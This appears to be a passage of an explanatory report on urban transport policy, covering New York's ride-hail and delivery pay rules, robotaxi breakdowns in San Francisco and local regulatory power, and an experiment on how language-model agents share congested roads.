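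| 30 minutes | $0.363 a minute | 53.3% | $0.681 a minute | $20.43 |
| Total | $17.48 | | | $30.05 |

About $12.57 of the payment therefore covers time and distance without a passenger. A driver who has a passenger for 53.3 percent of an hour earns the mileage payment plus $21.78 for time, which equals 36.3 cents for each of the 60 minutes.

Companies save money when the rate in the formula rises. The original formula used a rate of 58 percent for both time and distance, so a trip worth $17.40 before the adjustment paid $30. At 60 percent, it would pay $29, about 3.3 percent less. Parrott and Reich expected companies to raise the rate mainly by taking on fewer new drivers. *James Parrott tells the inside story of the first-ever pay floor*, in the newsletter Oversharing, describes the formula as an attempt to reduce congestion as well as raise pay.

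However, the TLC used one rate for the whole industry, which weakened each company's incentive. A company with a quarter of drivers' logged-in hours would have to raise its own rate from 58 to 66 percent to raise the industry's from 58 to 60 percent by itself, and its competitors would get the same 3.3 percent saving per trip without doing anything. The city originally planned to give each company its own rate and update it every six months, which would have let a company keep the full benefit of its own improvement.

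### Results from the first year

*New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard* (Koustas, Parrott and Reich, 2020) uses trip records to compare June 2018 with June 2019, the fifth month of the pay rule. The table's utilization figures come from Koustas and colleagues' summary of the study.

| Measure | June 2018 | June 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers' average hourly pay, before expenses | $28.27 | $30.75 | +8.8% |
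| Average pay per trip | $14.87 | $16.20 | +8.9% |
| Passengers' average wait | 5.8 minutes | 4.8 minutes | −18% |
| Utilization rate | 54.8% | 55.9% | +1.1 points |
| Companies' average commission | 15% | 12.5% | −2.5 points |

Fares before tolls and fees rose by 5.9 percent. In the year before the rule, companies had paid less than the future minimum on about half of all trips. After the rule's first month, they paid at least the minimum on 99 percent of trips for the rest of 2019. Pay per trip rose most, by 15.4 percent, in weekday off-peak hours, when it had been lowest. A minimum would produce this pattern, so it is fairly good evidence that the rule raised pay.

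The size of the effect is harder to determine because the vehicle cap and the state surcharge also began between the two Junes. Uber and Lyft stopped taking on new drivers in April 2019, and both went public that spring, which may have influenced their prices. Koustas and colleagues therefore describe their results as the "bundled effect" of these changes. Fares followed a similar path in Chicago, which had no pay rule. When the researchers estimate that drivers gained $340 million in 2019, they attribute the whole $1.33 increase in average pay per trip to the rule.

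The effect on traffic was probably small. For the same amount of passenger time, raising utilization from 54.8 to 55.9 percent reduces drivers' total hours by about 2 percent. But from April to December 2019 the companies provided 5.9 percent more trips than a year earlier, which could easily have outweighed that reduction. The pay rule alone probably does not explain passengers' shorter waits either, because fewer idle cars would normally make waits longer. A growing market can both shorten waits and keep drivers busier, because each neighborhood has more passengers and drivers to match.

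### How lockouts changed the measure

The utilization rate counts a driver's waiting time only while the driver is logged in, so a company can raise the rate by taking on fewer drivers or by locking drivers out of the app when business is slow. According to the TLC, Uber and Lyft used lockouts in at least 2019 and 2024, and for years they kept adding drivers without enough trips for them all.

The rule in force in 2024 gave the companies a strong reason to do this. Each January, the TLC calculated the industry's utilization rate for the previous year. If the rate was at least 53 percent, the formula used 58 percent for the coming year; otherwise, it used the actual rate. The rate had been 53.3 percent in the year to April 2024, so even a small drop could have made every trip in the following year much more expensive.

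Suppose drivers are logged in for 100,000 hours and carry passengers for 52,000 of them. The utilization rate is 52 percent, so the companies would have to pay $33.46 for a trip worth $17.40 before the adjustment. If they lock drivers out for 2,000 of the idle hours, the recorded rate rises to 52,000/98,000, or 53.1 percent. The formula then uses 58 percent, and the companies owe $30 for the same trip. Cutting logged-in time by 2 percent reduces what they owe for each trip by 10 percent, even though they carry the same passengers.

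A lockout can help reduce traffic if the driver goes home. But a driver who has already paid to rent a car for the week may park nearby and keep trying to log in. That driver is still waiting, but the time no longer counts under the pay rule. The TLC also described a "race to the bottom" between the companies. Drivers locked out of one app switch to the other company's, which then has too many drivers and a reason to lock some out too.

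The formula still used 58 percent in the spring of 2025, which suggests that the recorded rate for 2024 stayed above the threshold. Using 58 percent also left drivers with less pay than the formula was meant to provide, because at an actual rate of 53.3 percent, dividing by 58 percent covers only about 92 percent of their working time.

### What the city changed in 2025

The first of two amendments in 2025 replaced the single utilization rate with separate rates of 53.3 percent for time and 68.5 percent for distance. The TLC calculated both from data for the year ending in April 2024, before that year's lockouts. Utilization is higher by distance because waiting while parked adds time but no miles, so dividing expenses by the time rate would pay drivers for miles they didn't drive.

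The amendment also limits lockouts. A company must give a driver at least 72 hours' notice before restricting access on a given day. Once a driver logs in to accept trips, the company must keep the app open to that driver for 16 hours, and this period restarts after eight hours offline. The TLC chose 16 hours because many drivers work both rush hours and take a long break between them. Companies can still remove drivers without notice for misconduct or for refusing too many trips. Each violation of the access rules carries a $500 fine. Companies must also tell the TLC when they lock someone out to manage supply.

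Finally, the TLC stopped updating the utilization rates automatically each year. It will publish the actual figures but change the formula only through a new rule. This removes the immediate reward for lockouts but weakens the charge for idle time. If actual utilization fell to 48 percent, the formula would still use 53.3 percent. Until the TLC changed it, the formula would pay drivers for only about 90 percent of their working time, and a company that added too many drivers would owe no more for each trip.

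On August 1, 2025, the minimum rate per mile fell from $1.414 to $1.241 and the rate per minute rose from 60.5 to 65.9 cents, according to TLC's *Driver Pay Rates*. In comments on TLC's *Driver Minimum Pay Rule Amendment* (2025), drivers objected to the 12 percent cut in the mileage rate. The TLC had promised an increase of about 5 percent over 2024 for its sample trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes, but an inflation adjustment in March had already provided most of it. The August change added 32 cents, or 1.1 percent, to the minimum pay for that trip.

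The new rates raised pay for trips slower than about 19 mph and lowered it for faster ones. Pay for a 15-mile trip that took 25 minutes fell from $36.34 to $35.09. The drivers' complaint was right for fast trips, such as some airport runs at night, but not for typical trips in slow traffic.

The second amendment took effect in September 2025 and was much narrower. TLC's *Further Amendment of Rules Relating to Minimum Pay* (2025) proposed lowering the mileage rate for the part of a trip outside the city from $1.758 to $1.700.

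### The companies' objections

Uber and Lyft argued that the TLC should not decide when they could restrict drivers' access to their apps. The TLC replied that drivers buy or rent cars expecting to work, and that the rule still lets a company turn drivers away if it gives notice. Uber also feared that the rule might conflict with the city's limits on driving hours, but the TLC explained that companies may cut off a driver who reaches those limits.

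The companies also challenged the estimate of drivers' expenses. The TLC relied partly on a survey with a usable response rate of only 4.8 percent, and first assumed that cars had almost no value once their loans were paid off. It accepted the companies' objection to that assumption and lowered its per-mile figure from 87.1 to 85 cents. WageIndicator's *What NYC's 5% Ride-Hailing Pay Increase Really Means* reports that the overall raise shrank from a proposed 6.1 percent to 5 percent. The TLC defended the rest of its estimate by pointing to similar figures for fuel and insurance in a study Uber had paid for. But its estimate of the cost of acquiring a car, 28 cents a mile, was about twice the study's figure.

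Lyft predicted that higher pay would raise fares, reduce demand and leave drivers with less work. The TLC replied that companies had given such warnings for almost seven years without enough evidence that they were coming true. In its February 2026 license review, the TLC put drivers' median gross earnings at roughly $1,100 to $1,400 a week over the previous year, with a modest rise after the new pay rules. These figures are weak evidence either way because they don't subtract drivers' expenses and there is no comparison group.

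A separate city law would restrict the companies' power to remove drivers permanently. Uber and Lyft sued in 2026, saying the law would force them to keep dangerous drivers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026). A federal judge blocked the law, and Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* reports that unions have asked an appeals court to revive it.

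### Paying couriers by the hour or by the delivery

New York and Seattle both set minimum pay for delivery couriers but treat waiting time differently. New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing an hourly minimum in December 2023. The rate is now $22.13 and covers delivery time and some of the time couriers spend signed in between orders (Lebowitz, 2026, *'Really Precarious'*). Since January 2024, Seattle has required platforms to pay at least 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile for each delivery, or $5 if that is more, with time counted from when the courier accepts the order.

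A courier who is signed in for an hour and makes two deliveries, each taking 20 minutes and covering 3 miles, must be paid at least $22.04 under Seattle's rule and $22.13 under New York's if the whole hour counts. If only one of those orders comes in, the minimum falls to $11.02 in Seattle but stays the same in New York. A company in New York therefore has a reason to limit how many couriers are signed in, while in Seattle an extra courier costs it nothing until there is an order to deliver.

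The companies adapted to each city's pay rules. In New York, apps that used to let couriers sign in at any time began scheduling shifts. In Seattle, the apps kept adding couriers, according to the Center for New York City Affairs' *How New York Improved Worker Earnings, Ending a ‘Wild West’*.

New York couriers' earnings, including tips, rose from $11.72 an hour in early 2023 to $19.26 in early 2024, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *New Report Shows Mayor Adams, Commissioner Mayuga Deliver for Delivery Workers* (2024). This before-and-after comparison covers only couriers who had work, so it leaves out the losses of any who could no longer get shifts. Orders still grew to 3.3 million a week, 700,000 more than in December 2023, according to DCWP's *Delivery App Report* (2026).

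When the hourly minimum began, Uber Eats and DoorDash also made it harder to tip by hiding their tipping menus. The city estimates that this cost couriers $550 million (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Delivers More Than $100 Million for Delivery Workers Since January*). A law that took effect on January 26, 2026, requires apps to offer a tip option at checkout. Average tips rose from $1.18 to $2.29 per delivery within weeks, which is strong evidence that the menus affected tipping. The hourly minimum also began to cover couriers for grocery apps on January 26.

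### What happened to couriers in Seattle

An, Garin and Kovak (2025), in *Delivering Higher Pay?*, tested Seattle's rule with data from Gridwise, an app that drivers use to track their work across platforms. They compared drivers who had worked mainly in and around Seattle with drivers elsewhere in Washington State, from five months before the rule to about six months after. The table shows the results for drivers who had been making more than about 20 deliveries a month.

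| Measure | Average before the rule | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay per delivery | $4.88 | +$4.09 |
| Tips per delivery | $5.13 | −$1.51 |
| Total pay per delivery, including adjustments | $10.37 | +$3.56 |
| Deliveries per month, for drivers still working | – | −26% |
| Total monthly delivery earnings | $1,072 | No lasting change |

Across all deliveries in Seattle, average base pay rose from $5.37 to $12.52. The effect in the table is smaller because the drivers it covers also made many deliveries outside the city. Their earnings rose in the first month, but then the number of deliveries fell. With 26 percent fewer deliveries at $13.93 each, a driver earns almost exactly as much as before.

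Deliveries fell partly because customers ordered less. DoorDash, Instacart and Uber Eats added fees of about $5 to Seattle orders, and Uber Eats and Instacart removed the option to tip at checkout. New drivers also joined, and within three months they were making most of the deliveries in the Seattle data. An and colleagues explain that if anyone can sign up, higher pay per delivery attracts more drivers until the extra waiting cancels out the raise.

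Drivers' working hours showed no clear decline, although the estimates are imprecise. On Uber Eats and Grubhub, where the data allowed a closer look, utilization fell by 11 percentage points and waits between deliveries grew by about five minutes. Drivers also traveled roughly a quarter of a mile farther between one delivery and the next pickup. A rule meant to raise pay seems to have added empty driving, which New York's ride-hailing formula was meant to reduce.

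Seattle's own figures look better. The city's *App-Based Worker Research* reports average pay of $15.98 per hour online after expenses, compared with an outside estimate of as little as $3.17 before the rule. The figures come from different analyses, so the gap may partly reflect differences in method. An and colleagues followed the same drivers over time and had a comparison group, so their study is better evidence of the rule's effect on existing drivers. However, Gridwise covers only about a tenth of platform drivers, and the companies may have changed fees and tipping partly to turn people against the law. If so, the law's long-term effects could be less discouraging.

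New York's experience suggests that paying for waiting time can avoid Seattle's result, but only if companies limit who can work. These limits reduce couriers' freedom to choose their hours. They also make access to the app more valuable, so the threat of losing it gives companies more control over couriers.

### Who is responsible for fast e-bikes

An hourly rate should reduce couriers' reason to rush, since finishing an order sooner does not raise their pay for that hour. But a company still benefits when couriers complete more orders, and it can remove those who are too slow. Lebowitz reports that DCWP's October 2026 review linked the fear of removal to unsafe riding. One courier who used a car complained that DoorDash removed him after telling him he was not driving fast enough.

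New York City has limited e-bikes to 15 mph since 2025. The limit applies to the rider, whatever deadline the app sets. On a two-mile delivery, riding at 15 mph instead of 25 adds just over three minutes, or about an hour over 20 deliveries. Unlike a rental scooter company, a delivery app usually cannot use a geofence to slow the bike, because couriers supply their own.

On December 3, 2026, the city council passed six more e-bike bills. One would ban Class 3 e-bikes, whose motors can take them to 25 mph. Sales would end one year after the mayor signs the bill, and use would end after three years (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *NYC Council votes to prohibit electric bikes capable of speeds 25 mph*, 2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani has 30 days to sign the bills, veto them or let them become law without his signature.

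The council cited a rise in e-bike crashes, which killed 13 people and injured 738 in the first half of 2026, up from 10 and 601 a year earlier. These totals do not show how many crashes involved couriers or Class 3 bikes, so they are not enough to determine how many injuries the ban would prevent. About 65,000 couriers use e-bikes or similar vehicles in the city.

Couriers who own these bikes would bear most of the cost of the ban. The package includes vouchers for slower models, but the city has not yet set aside money for them. Los Deliveristas Unidos, a couriers' group, had asked for $100 million and a five-year transition, according to *NYC Council poised to pass sweeping e-bike safety measures including speed limits* (Gonella, 2026).

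Another of the bills requires the apps themselves to check that couriers' mopeds comply with the law. They are well placed to do this because they already decide who can work. But the cheapest way to comply is to remove any courier whose moped fails the check, so the courier may still bear the cost. Couriers' groups oppose the bill for that reason.

A law due to take effect in January 2027 would require delivery apps to give couriers notice, a reason and an appeal before removing them permanently. Temporary lockouts would remain largely unregulated. On October 28, 2026, Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued to block the law (Lebowitz, 2026, *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*). The companies argue that explaining removals would help people commit fraud and could expose customers who report misconduct. The council plans to vote on more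 e-bike bills in early 2027. Some proposals introduced in September target the tight deadlines that apps set (Chen, 2026, *NYC delivery workers fear e-bike bills would bring more police stops*).

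## Robotaxis and the limits of city authority

New York can freeze vehicle licenses and set ride-hailing drivers' pay because it licenses the industry. In most states, cities have no such power over ride-hailing, and California's cities do not license driverless taxis either. But when a robotaxi fleet fails, the city's firefighters, bus operators and 911 dispatchers have to deal with it. This happened in San Francisco during a power outage in December 2025 and again at its July 4 fireworks in 2026.

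### One program in every car

Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, has about 4,000 driverless vehicles in 15 cities, up from 700 in early 2025, according to *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026). Cars that run the same software tend to react similarly to an unfamiliar situation, while people's reactions vary.

Suppose 800 human drivers reach an odd road layout that confuses 1 percent of drivers enough to make them stop. About eight will stop, and very rarely more than 20. Now suppose 800 cars share a program that fails completely in 1 percent of odd situations. The average is still eight stopped cars per situation, but each time either none stop or all 800 do. Real fleets fall in between, because no two cars encounter exactly the same scene. The average failure rate does not show this difference, but a city has to prepare for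 the day when hundreds of cars stop. Experiments with AI agents show the same kind of correlated behavior.

In November 2026, three Waymos drove into the same construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from freeways, citing the company's "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, although the order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

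A shared program also makes problems easier to fix. Waymo can correct a fault in every car with one update, much faster than a city could retrain thousands of drivers.

### The power outage of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes requests confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the checks early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

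A hypothetical example shows how such a backlog can stop much of a fleet. Suppose 800 cars each need help once every 100 minutes of driving, and 20 employees can each answer one request a minute. The cars make at most eight requests a minute, so they rarely wait long. If an outage makes each car need help every 20 minutes of driving, the fleet would at first make 40 requests a minute, twice what the staff can handle. Stopped cars would accumulate until only 400 were still moving, because those 400 would make 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer. The other 400 would be standing in the street, each for about 20 minutes. With 1,600 cars and the same staff, 1,200 would be stuck, each for about an hour.

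The actual numbers come from Waymo and the city.

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Waymo cars operating in the outage area, noon to 11 p.m. | 829 |
| Stops of two minutes or more in which a car needed outside help | 1,593 |
| Share of those stops that ended with the car driving on by itself | Over 96% |
| Times someone had to retrieve a car | At least 63 |
| Robotaxi incidents in city records, 2 p.m. to midnight | 42 |
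| Incidents in city records on the previous Saturday | 6 |

The first three figures are Waymo's, and the incident counts come from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with state regulators. The retrieval count comes from a city hearing in March 2026. Robotaxis stalled more than 1,500 times, about twice per car on average. A summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistakenly gives this as the number of stalled cars.

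Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day, but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Every recorded stop lasted at least two minutes, so the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total. The total could be much higher, but Waymo asked regulators to keep the details confidential and declined at the hearing to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

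City records show that a stopped Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and another delayed a transit vehicle for 41. Robotaxis also blocked fire crews on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold.

Waymo blamed the citywide gridlock mainly on the outage. SFMTA agreed that the effects of the outage and the robotaxis were hard to separate, and most of the day's additional 911 calls were unrelated to robotaxis. But the agency thought its records missed many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency. The records are good evidence that robotaxis delayed emergency crews and transit, but they do not show how much of the gridlock the cars caused.

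Afterward, Waymo began updating its software to recognize regional outages, so that cars would cross intersections with dead traffic signals more decisively. By March it had also given hotline staff more training and introduced a way to prioritize the most urgent problems. It would not disclose how many cars it had for each remote employee or when it would add capacity. In the example above, those two factors determine how much of the fleet gets stuck.

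### The fireworks of July 4, 2026

The July 4 jam is harder to reconstruct. The robotaxis stuck near the fireworks were among dozens stranded in the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that Waymo's cars had struggled as crowds and traffic grew, and that by the end of the July 4th show they were "immobilized in travel lanes" and had brought traffic to a standstill. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup games, and would work with the city on what it had learned. The passages quoted in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) don't include the number of vehicles, how long the disruption lasted, or any specific change by Waymo.

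More people also came that night than expected, many of them in their own cars (Barmann, 2026, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*). Uber sent the city a letter blaming Waymo for key obstructions, but the two companies compete for passengers. It is fairly clear that stranded robotaxis made the jam worse, but there is no reliable estimate of how much.

Lurie wanted companies to prove that they could keep traffic moving at such events before deploying there. One city supervisor asked departments to explain the gridlock, and another called for a hearing on how to manage such problems better before Fleet Week in October (SFCTA, *Executive Director's Report*, 2026). Lurie also backed a bill in Congress on how autonomous vehicles behave around first responders (DiFeliciantonio, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, 2026).

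### Who gives permission

San Francisco had to ask the state for help because of preemption, which lets a higher level of government remove a subject from a city's control. About two-thirds of US states had barred local governments from regulating ride-hailing companies by 2023, according to *Data for Environmentally Sustainable and Inclusive Urban Mobility* (Chitturi and Puentes, 2023). By contrast, Los Angeles could demand trip data from scooter companies because it issued their permits.

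In California, a driverless taxi company needs two approvals, both from state agencies rather than cities. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and under what conditions the cars may drive. The Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and reviews its passenger safety plan. After the DMV approved a larger operating area for Waymo on November 21, 2025, the company asked the CPUC to approve an updated safety plan for that area (Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*).

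A city can take part in the CPUC's proceedings, but only as one party among many. After the outage, SFMTA asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that become more demanding as their fleets grow, and to test those plans with local agencies. It also asked for public data on the number, length and location of stops. It warned that ride-hailing companies had fought over similar confidentiality claims for more than a decade.

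### San Diego asks for control

On September 14, 2026, San Diego's city council unanimously passed a resolution urging state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Driverless taxis had been in the news for getting in the way of first responders (Trevellyan, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026). The resolution is a request, so it puts no new duty on Waymo.

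Two months later, local transportation officials were still asking for more control. By then they could also cite the freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

### Minneapolis and its human monitors

Minnesota has no clear state law on driverless cars. According to MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026), lawmakers from both parties wanted one in spring 2026 but could not agree on its terms, and it is uncertain whether cities may act on their own. Waymo has been testing in Minneapolis since November 2025 with people behind the wheel, but does not yet take customers.

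On October 1, 2026, the Minneapolis City Council passed an ordinance requiring a human safety monitor in every driverless ride-hailing car. The monitor would need a driver's license, immediate access to the controls and at least the minimum wage. The rule would have taken effect in October 2027. Supporters wanted to protect thousands of drivers' jobs and also cited safety and the San Francisco outage.

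Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the city council's autonomous rideshare rules. His spokesperson called them "a back door ban" that would invite the state to preempt the city, and Waymo also called them a de facto ban. Frey wanted the state to take the lead. On October 15, seven council members voted to override the veto, two short of the nine needed. Supporters promised to try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

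A monitor on board could have solved part of San Francisco's problem by driving the car out of the ambulance's way without waiting for the hotline. But if a monitor costs $20 an hour and the car completes two rides an hour, each ride costs $10 more, which removes much of the reason to run a car without a driver. To deal only with stranded cars, a city would do better to require a response time and enough staff nearby to meet it. Because this would not protect drivers' jobs, it would not satisfy many of the ordinance's supporters.

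### St. Paul studies first

The day before the override vote, the council in neighboring St. Paul asked its planning commission to study driverless vehicles and suggest rules on safety, data sharing and worker protections. The commission is to hear from disability advocates and ride-hailing drivers, among others. Council president Rebecca Noecker said it was too early to know whether human monitors were the answer, according to MPR News' *Driverless vehicles, rideshares like Waymo, could see regulation in St. Paul* (2026).

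St. Paul loses little by waiting while Waymo has no paying customers there. But the state could pass a preemption law before the city has any rules or evidence to defend. A study could still help, because it would give the city specific proposals to put to state lawmakers.

### Local harm and statewide service

Cities argue that they bear the harm from robotaxis and know their own streets. A state agency may not know which alley a fire engine needs or where buses cannot get past a stopped car. Chitturi and Puentes add that cities need power over the private companies that affect local transportation because cities are responsible for keeping it safe and accessible.

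The argument for state control is that separate local rules would break up a service that crosses city limits. A trip from San Francisco to Palo Alto can pass through about a dozen other cities and towns. If one of them required a human monitor, the operator would have to put one in the car, route around that city or refuse the trip. A city could also use safety rules to protect local drivers from competition.

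If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, delaying them also leads to more injuries. A July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found that Waymo's vehicles were involved in crashes at a lower rate than cars with human drivers, as Rogelberg reported. This is a good reason not to ban them. But crash rates don't measure delays like the 40 minutes an ambulance spent behind a stopped car, and a fleet that rarely crashes can still block a whole district in an emergency.

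State control can be strict. California's DMV took Waymo off the freeways statewide, which no single city could have done. A reasonable division would leave driving standards to the state and give cities a say over emergencies, large events and access to particular streets. The state would also have to require companies to share the data that cities need for those decisions.

### What a city can do without a license

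A city that can't license robotaxis usually still controls its curbs. It can create loading zones where robotaxis may stop, or ban stopping on a street that fire engines use. Such rules are legally safer if they cover every vehicle, because a court might see a rule for robotaxis alone as a form of licensing.

San Francisco also controls which vehicles may use Market Street, its main downtown street. In August 2025 it let Waymo and a limited number of Uber and Lyft black cars carry passengers there, and began an evaluation (City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Announces Next Phase of Waymo Operations on Market Street*). Access to a valuable street gives Waymo a reason to cooperate with the city.

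Cities can generally ticket an illegally parked robotaxi like any other vehicle. But a $100 ticket for each of the 63 retrievals during the outage would have totaled $6,300, too little to persuade a company to hire more remote staff. A fee for each minute a car blocks a lane would be closer to a marginal-cost charge, but a city would probably need the state's permission to impose it.

A city has more leverage at an airport it owns, where it can often require a permit for commercial pickups and attach conditions, such as a limit on waiting cars or a duty to report stoppages. SFMTA has found that companies cooperate most while waiting for a permit decision, so a city should agree on these conditions with them before it grants access. The conditions may not apply outside the airport.

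Cities can also negotiate with companies. SFCTA is using federal funding to develop emergency protocols with a neighboring county's transportation authority, and supervisors have asked Waymo to take part. An agreement can cover matters a city has no power to legislate on, such as how quickly someone answers the hotline. But the agreement is hard to enforce if the company loses interest, unless the city can withhold something the company wants.

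Finally, a city can publish its own incident records. San Francisco combined emergency calls, complaints and reports from firefighters and transit operators, and needed no one's permission. These records are far from complete, since Waymo logged about 38 stops for every incident the city recorded, but they put pressure on the company. At a state conference in January 2026, Waymo acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which stopped cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). By mid-February it had disclosed the 1,593 stops.

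## How groups of AI agents use a shared resource

Like Waymo's cars, AI agents may act alike if they share software, such as a *language model* (an AI system that generates text and can also choose between options). This can happen even when each agent works for a different person. In 2026, several researchers tested this by having groups of agents share roads and other limited resources.

### Fifty agents and two roads

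In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 AI agents the same daily commute. Each morning, every agent chose one of two identical roads without communicating with the others. A road's travel time rose linearly with the number of agents on it, from 20 minutes when empty to 100 minutes when all 50 chose it. All the agents used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. Before each choice, an agent saw the rules, the roads it had taken over the past five days and its travel times on those days. Its instructions asked it to consider how other drivers might react to the same information.

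If a share p of the agents takes one road, the average trip in minutes is

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)².

The average trip takes 60 minutes when the agents split evenly between the roads, and the average depends only on how far the group is from that split. A crowd that stays on one road therefore loses as much time as one that moves back and forth between the roads. The even split is also the user equilibrium, since an agent that switched roads would take 61.6 minutes instead of 60. Selfish choices do no harm if the agents can predict one another, so there is no need for a charge. If every agent chose a road by flipping a coin, the average trip would take 60.8 minutes.

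The researchers tried four kinds of daily message, with ten runs of 60 days each. The table gives the median run.

| Daily message | What the agents did | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost all switched roads every day | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times | About 70% took the road that had been quicker | 71 |
| Tip naming the emptier road | Split fairly evenly | 64 |
| Tip plus a warning | About 96% used the same road day after day | 95 |

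When the agents received no message, they reacted to their own slow trips at the same time. In one run, 29 agents took the slower road and 21 took the other. The next day, all 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on one road.

### One sentence of warning

The one-sentence warning was that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch to the emptier road, which might then become congested. Adding this warning lengthened the average trip by about half an hour. When 47 agents share a road, each takes 95.2 minutes, but a single agent that switched to the other road would take 26.4 minutes.

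The agents probably stayed because each expected the others to move. Nobody moved, so the next morning's message named the same empty road and repeated the same warning. In the run the researchers examined, 89 percent of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. This fits the explanation, but a model's stated reason does not reliably show how it made its choice.

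Experience helped little. Most agents had a history of slow trips on the crowded road and had not recently tried the empty one. In smaller groups of 20, the few agents that tried the empty road went back to the crowded one the next day, even though their trip had been fast. Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning reduced the average travel time only to 86 minutes. All ten groups were still stuck after 100 days.

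The agents did respond when the message changed. Thirty days into another test, the researchers replaced the tip and warning with plain travel times. The next morning, at least 96 percent of the agents chose the emptier road, so the jam moved there. From the sixth day after the change, trips averaged 67 to 74 minutes.

### Warning only some of the agents

When agents receive only travel times, about 70 percent choose the emptier road, which is too many. When they receive the tip and warning, only about 4 percent do. If a share w of the agents receives the tip and warning and the rest receive only travel times, the share choosing the emptier road should be about 0.70(1 − w) + 0.04w. This equals one half when w is about 0.30.

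| Agents warned, out of 20 | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 |
| 5 | 65 |
| 10 | 69 |
| 15 | 80 |
| 20 | 95 |

Warning five of the 20 (25 percent) worked best, close to the predicted 30 percent. The formula predicts an average of about 60 minutes for that group, but the actual average was longer because the split varied from day to day.

Giving everyone the tip without the warning worked about as well, at 64 minutes in the larger groups. Warning a minority is therefore useful mainly for correcting the other agents' overreaction to travel times. The sender would also need to know how the agents respond to each message, which varies by model.

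### Other models and more reasoning

Ezaki and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The warning made both models more likely to avoid the emptier road, but lengthened trips by only about 3 and 5 minutes. Without the warning, only about a quarter of these agents had followed the tip, so they had less room to change. Their choices also became steadier, which offset part of the added travel time.

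Many models can reason through a problem at length before answering. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 mini's trips averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning, compared with about 92 with reasoning off. The warning still made trips longer than the tip alone did, but no group got stuck on one road.

The newer GPT-6 Luna behaved differently. Without reasoning, its agents' trips took 68 minutes with the tip and 78 with the warning. At its default reasoning setting, they took 92 minutes with the tip alone and 90 with the warning. In one run with only the tip, 88 percent of the stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, so the agents seem to have considered this without being warned. A message that works well for one model can therefore fail when its users upgrade to the next.

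### People on the same roads

The researchers then had 240 people play the game in 12 groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter trips. Trips averaged 62 minutes whether people saw travel times or the tip and warning, about the same as if they had chosen roads by flipping coins. Some people usually took the emptier road and others usually avoided it, and most kept to their habits, so their choices largely balanced out. The agents lacked this variety, and when shown the tip and warning, 98 of 100 followed the tip less than a tenth of the time, compared with 11 of 120 people.

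The agents' instructions, unlike the people's, asked them to consider how others might react, which may explain part of the difference.

Another 240 people shared the roads with agents, and everyone received the tip and warning.

| Group | Agents' average trip (minutes) | People's average trip (minutes) | Group average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 15 people | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 agents, 10 people | 67 | 57 | 62 |
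| 15 agents, 5 people | 80 | 44 | 71 |

If 15 agents take one road and five people take the other, the agents' trips last 80 minutes and the people's last 40. The actual results were close to this because people learned to take the road the agents avoided. They learned this without knowing how many agents there were. On average, they guessed that 63 to 69 percent of the players were AI, whether the true share was 25, 50 or 75 percent.

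With ten agents in the group, the agents' trips took about nine minutes longer than the people's, although the group average of 62 minutes looks nearly ideal. If these agents were acting for clients, the clients would lose time to people who chose for themselves. Similarly, drivers who follow a navigation app's detours can lose out to drivers who ignore the app.

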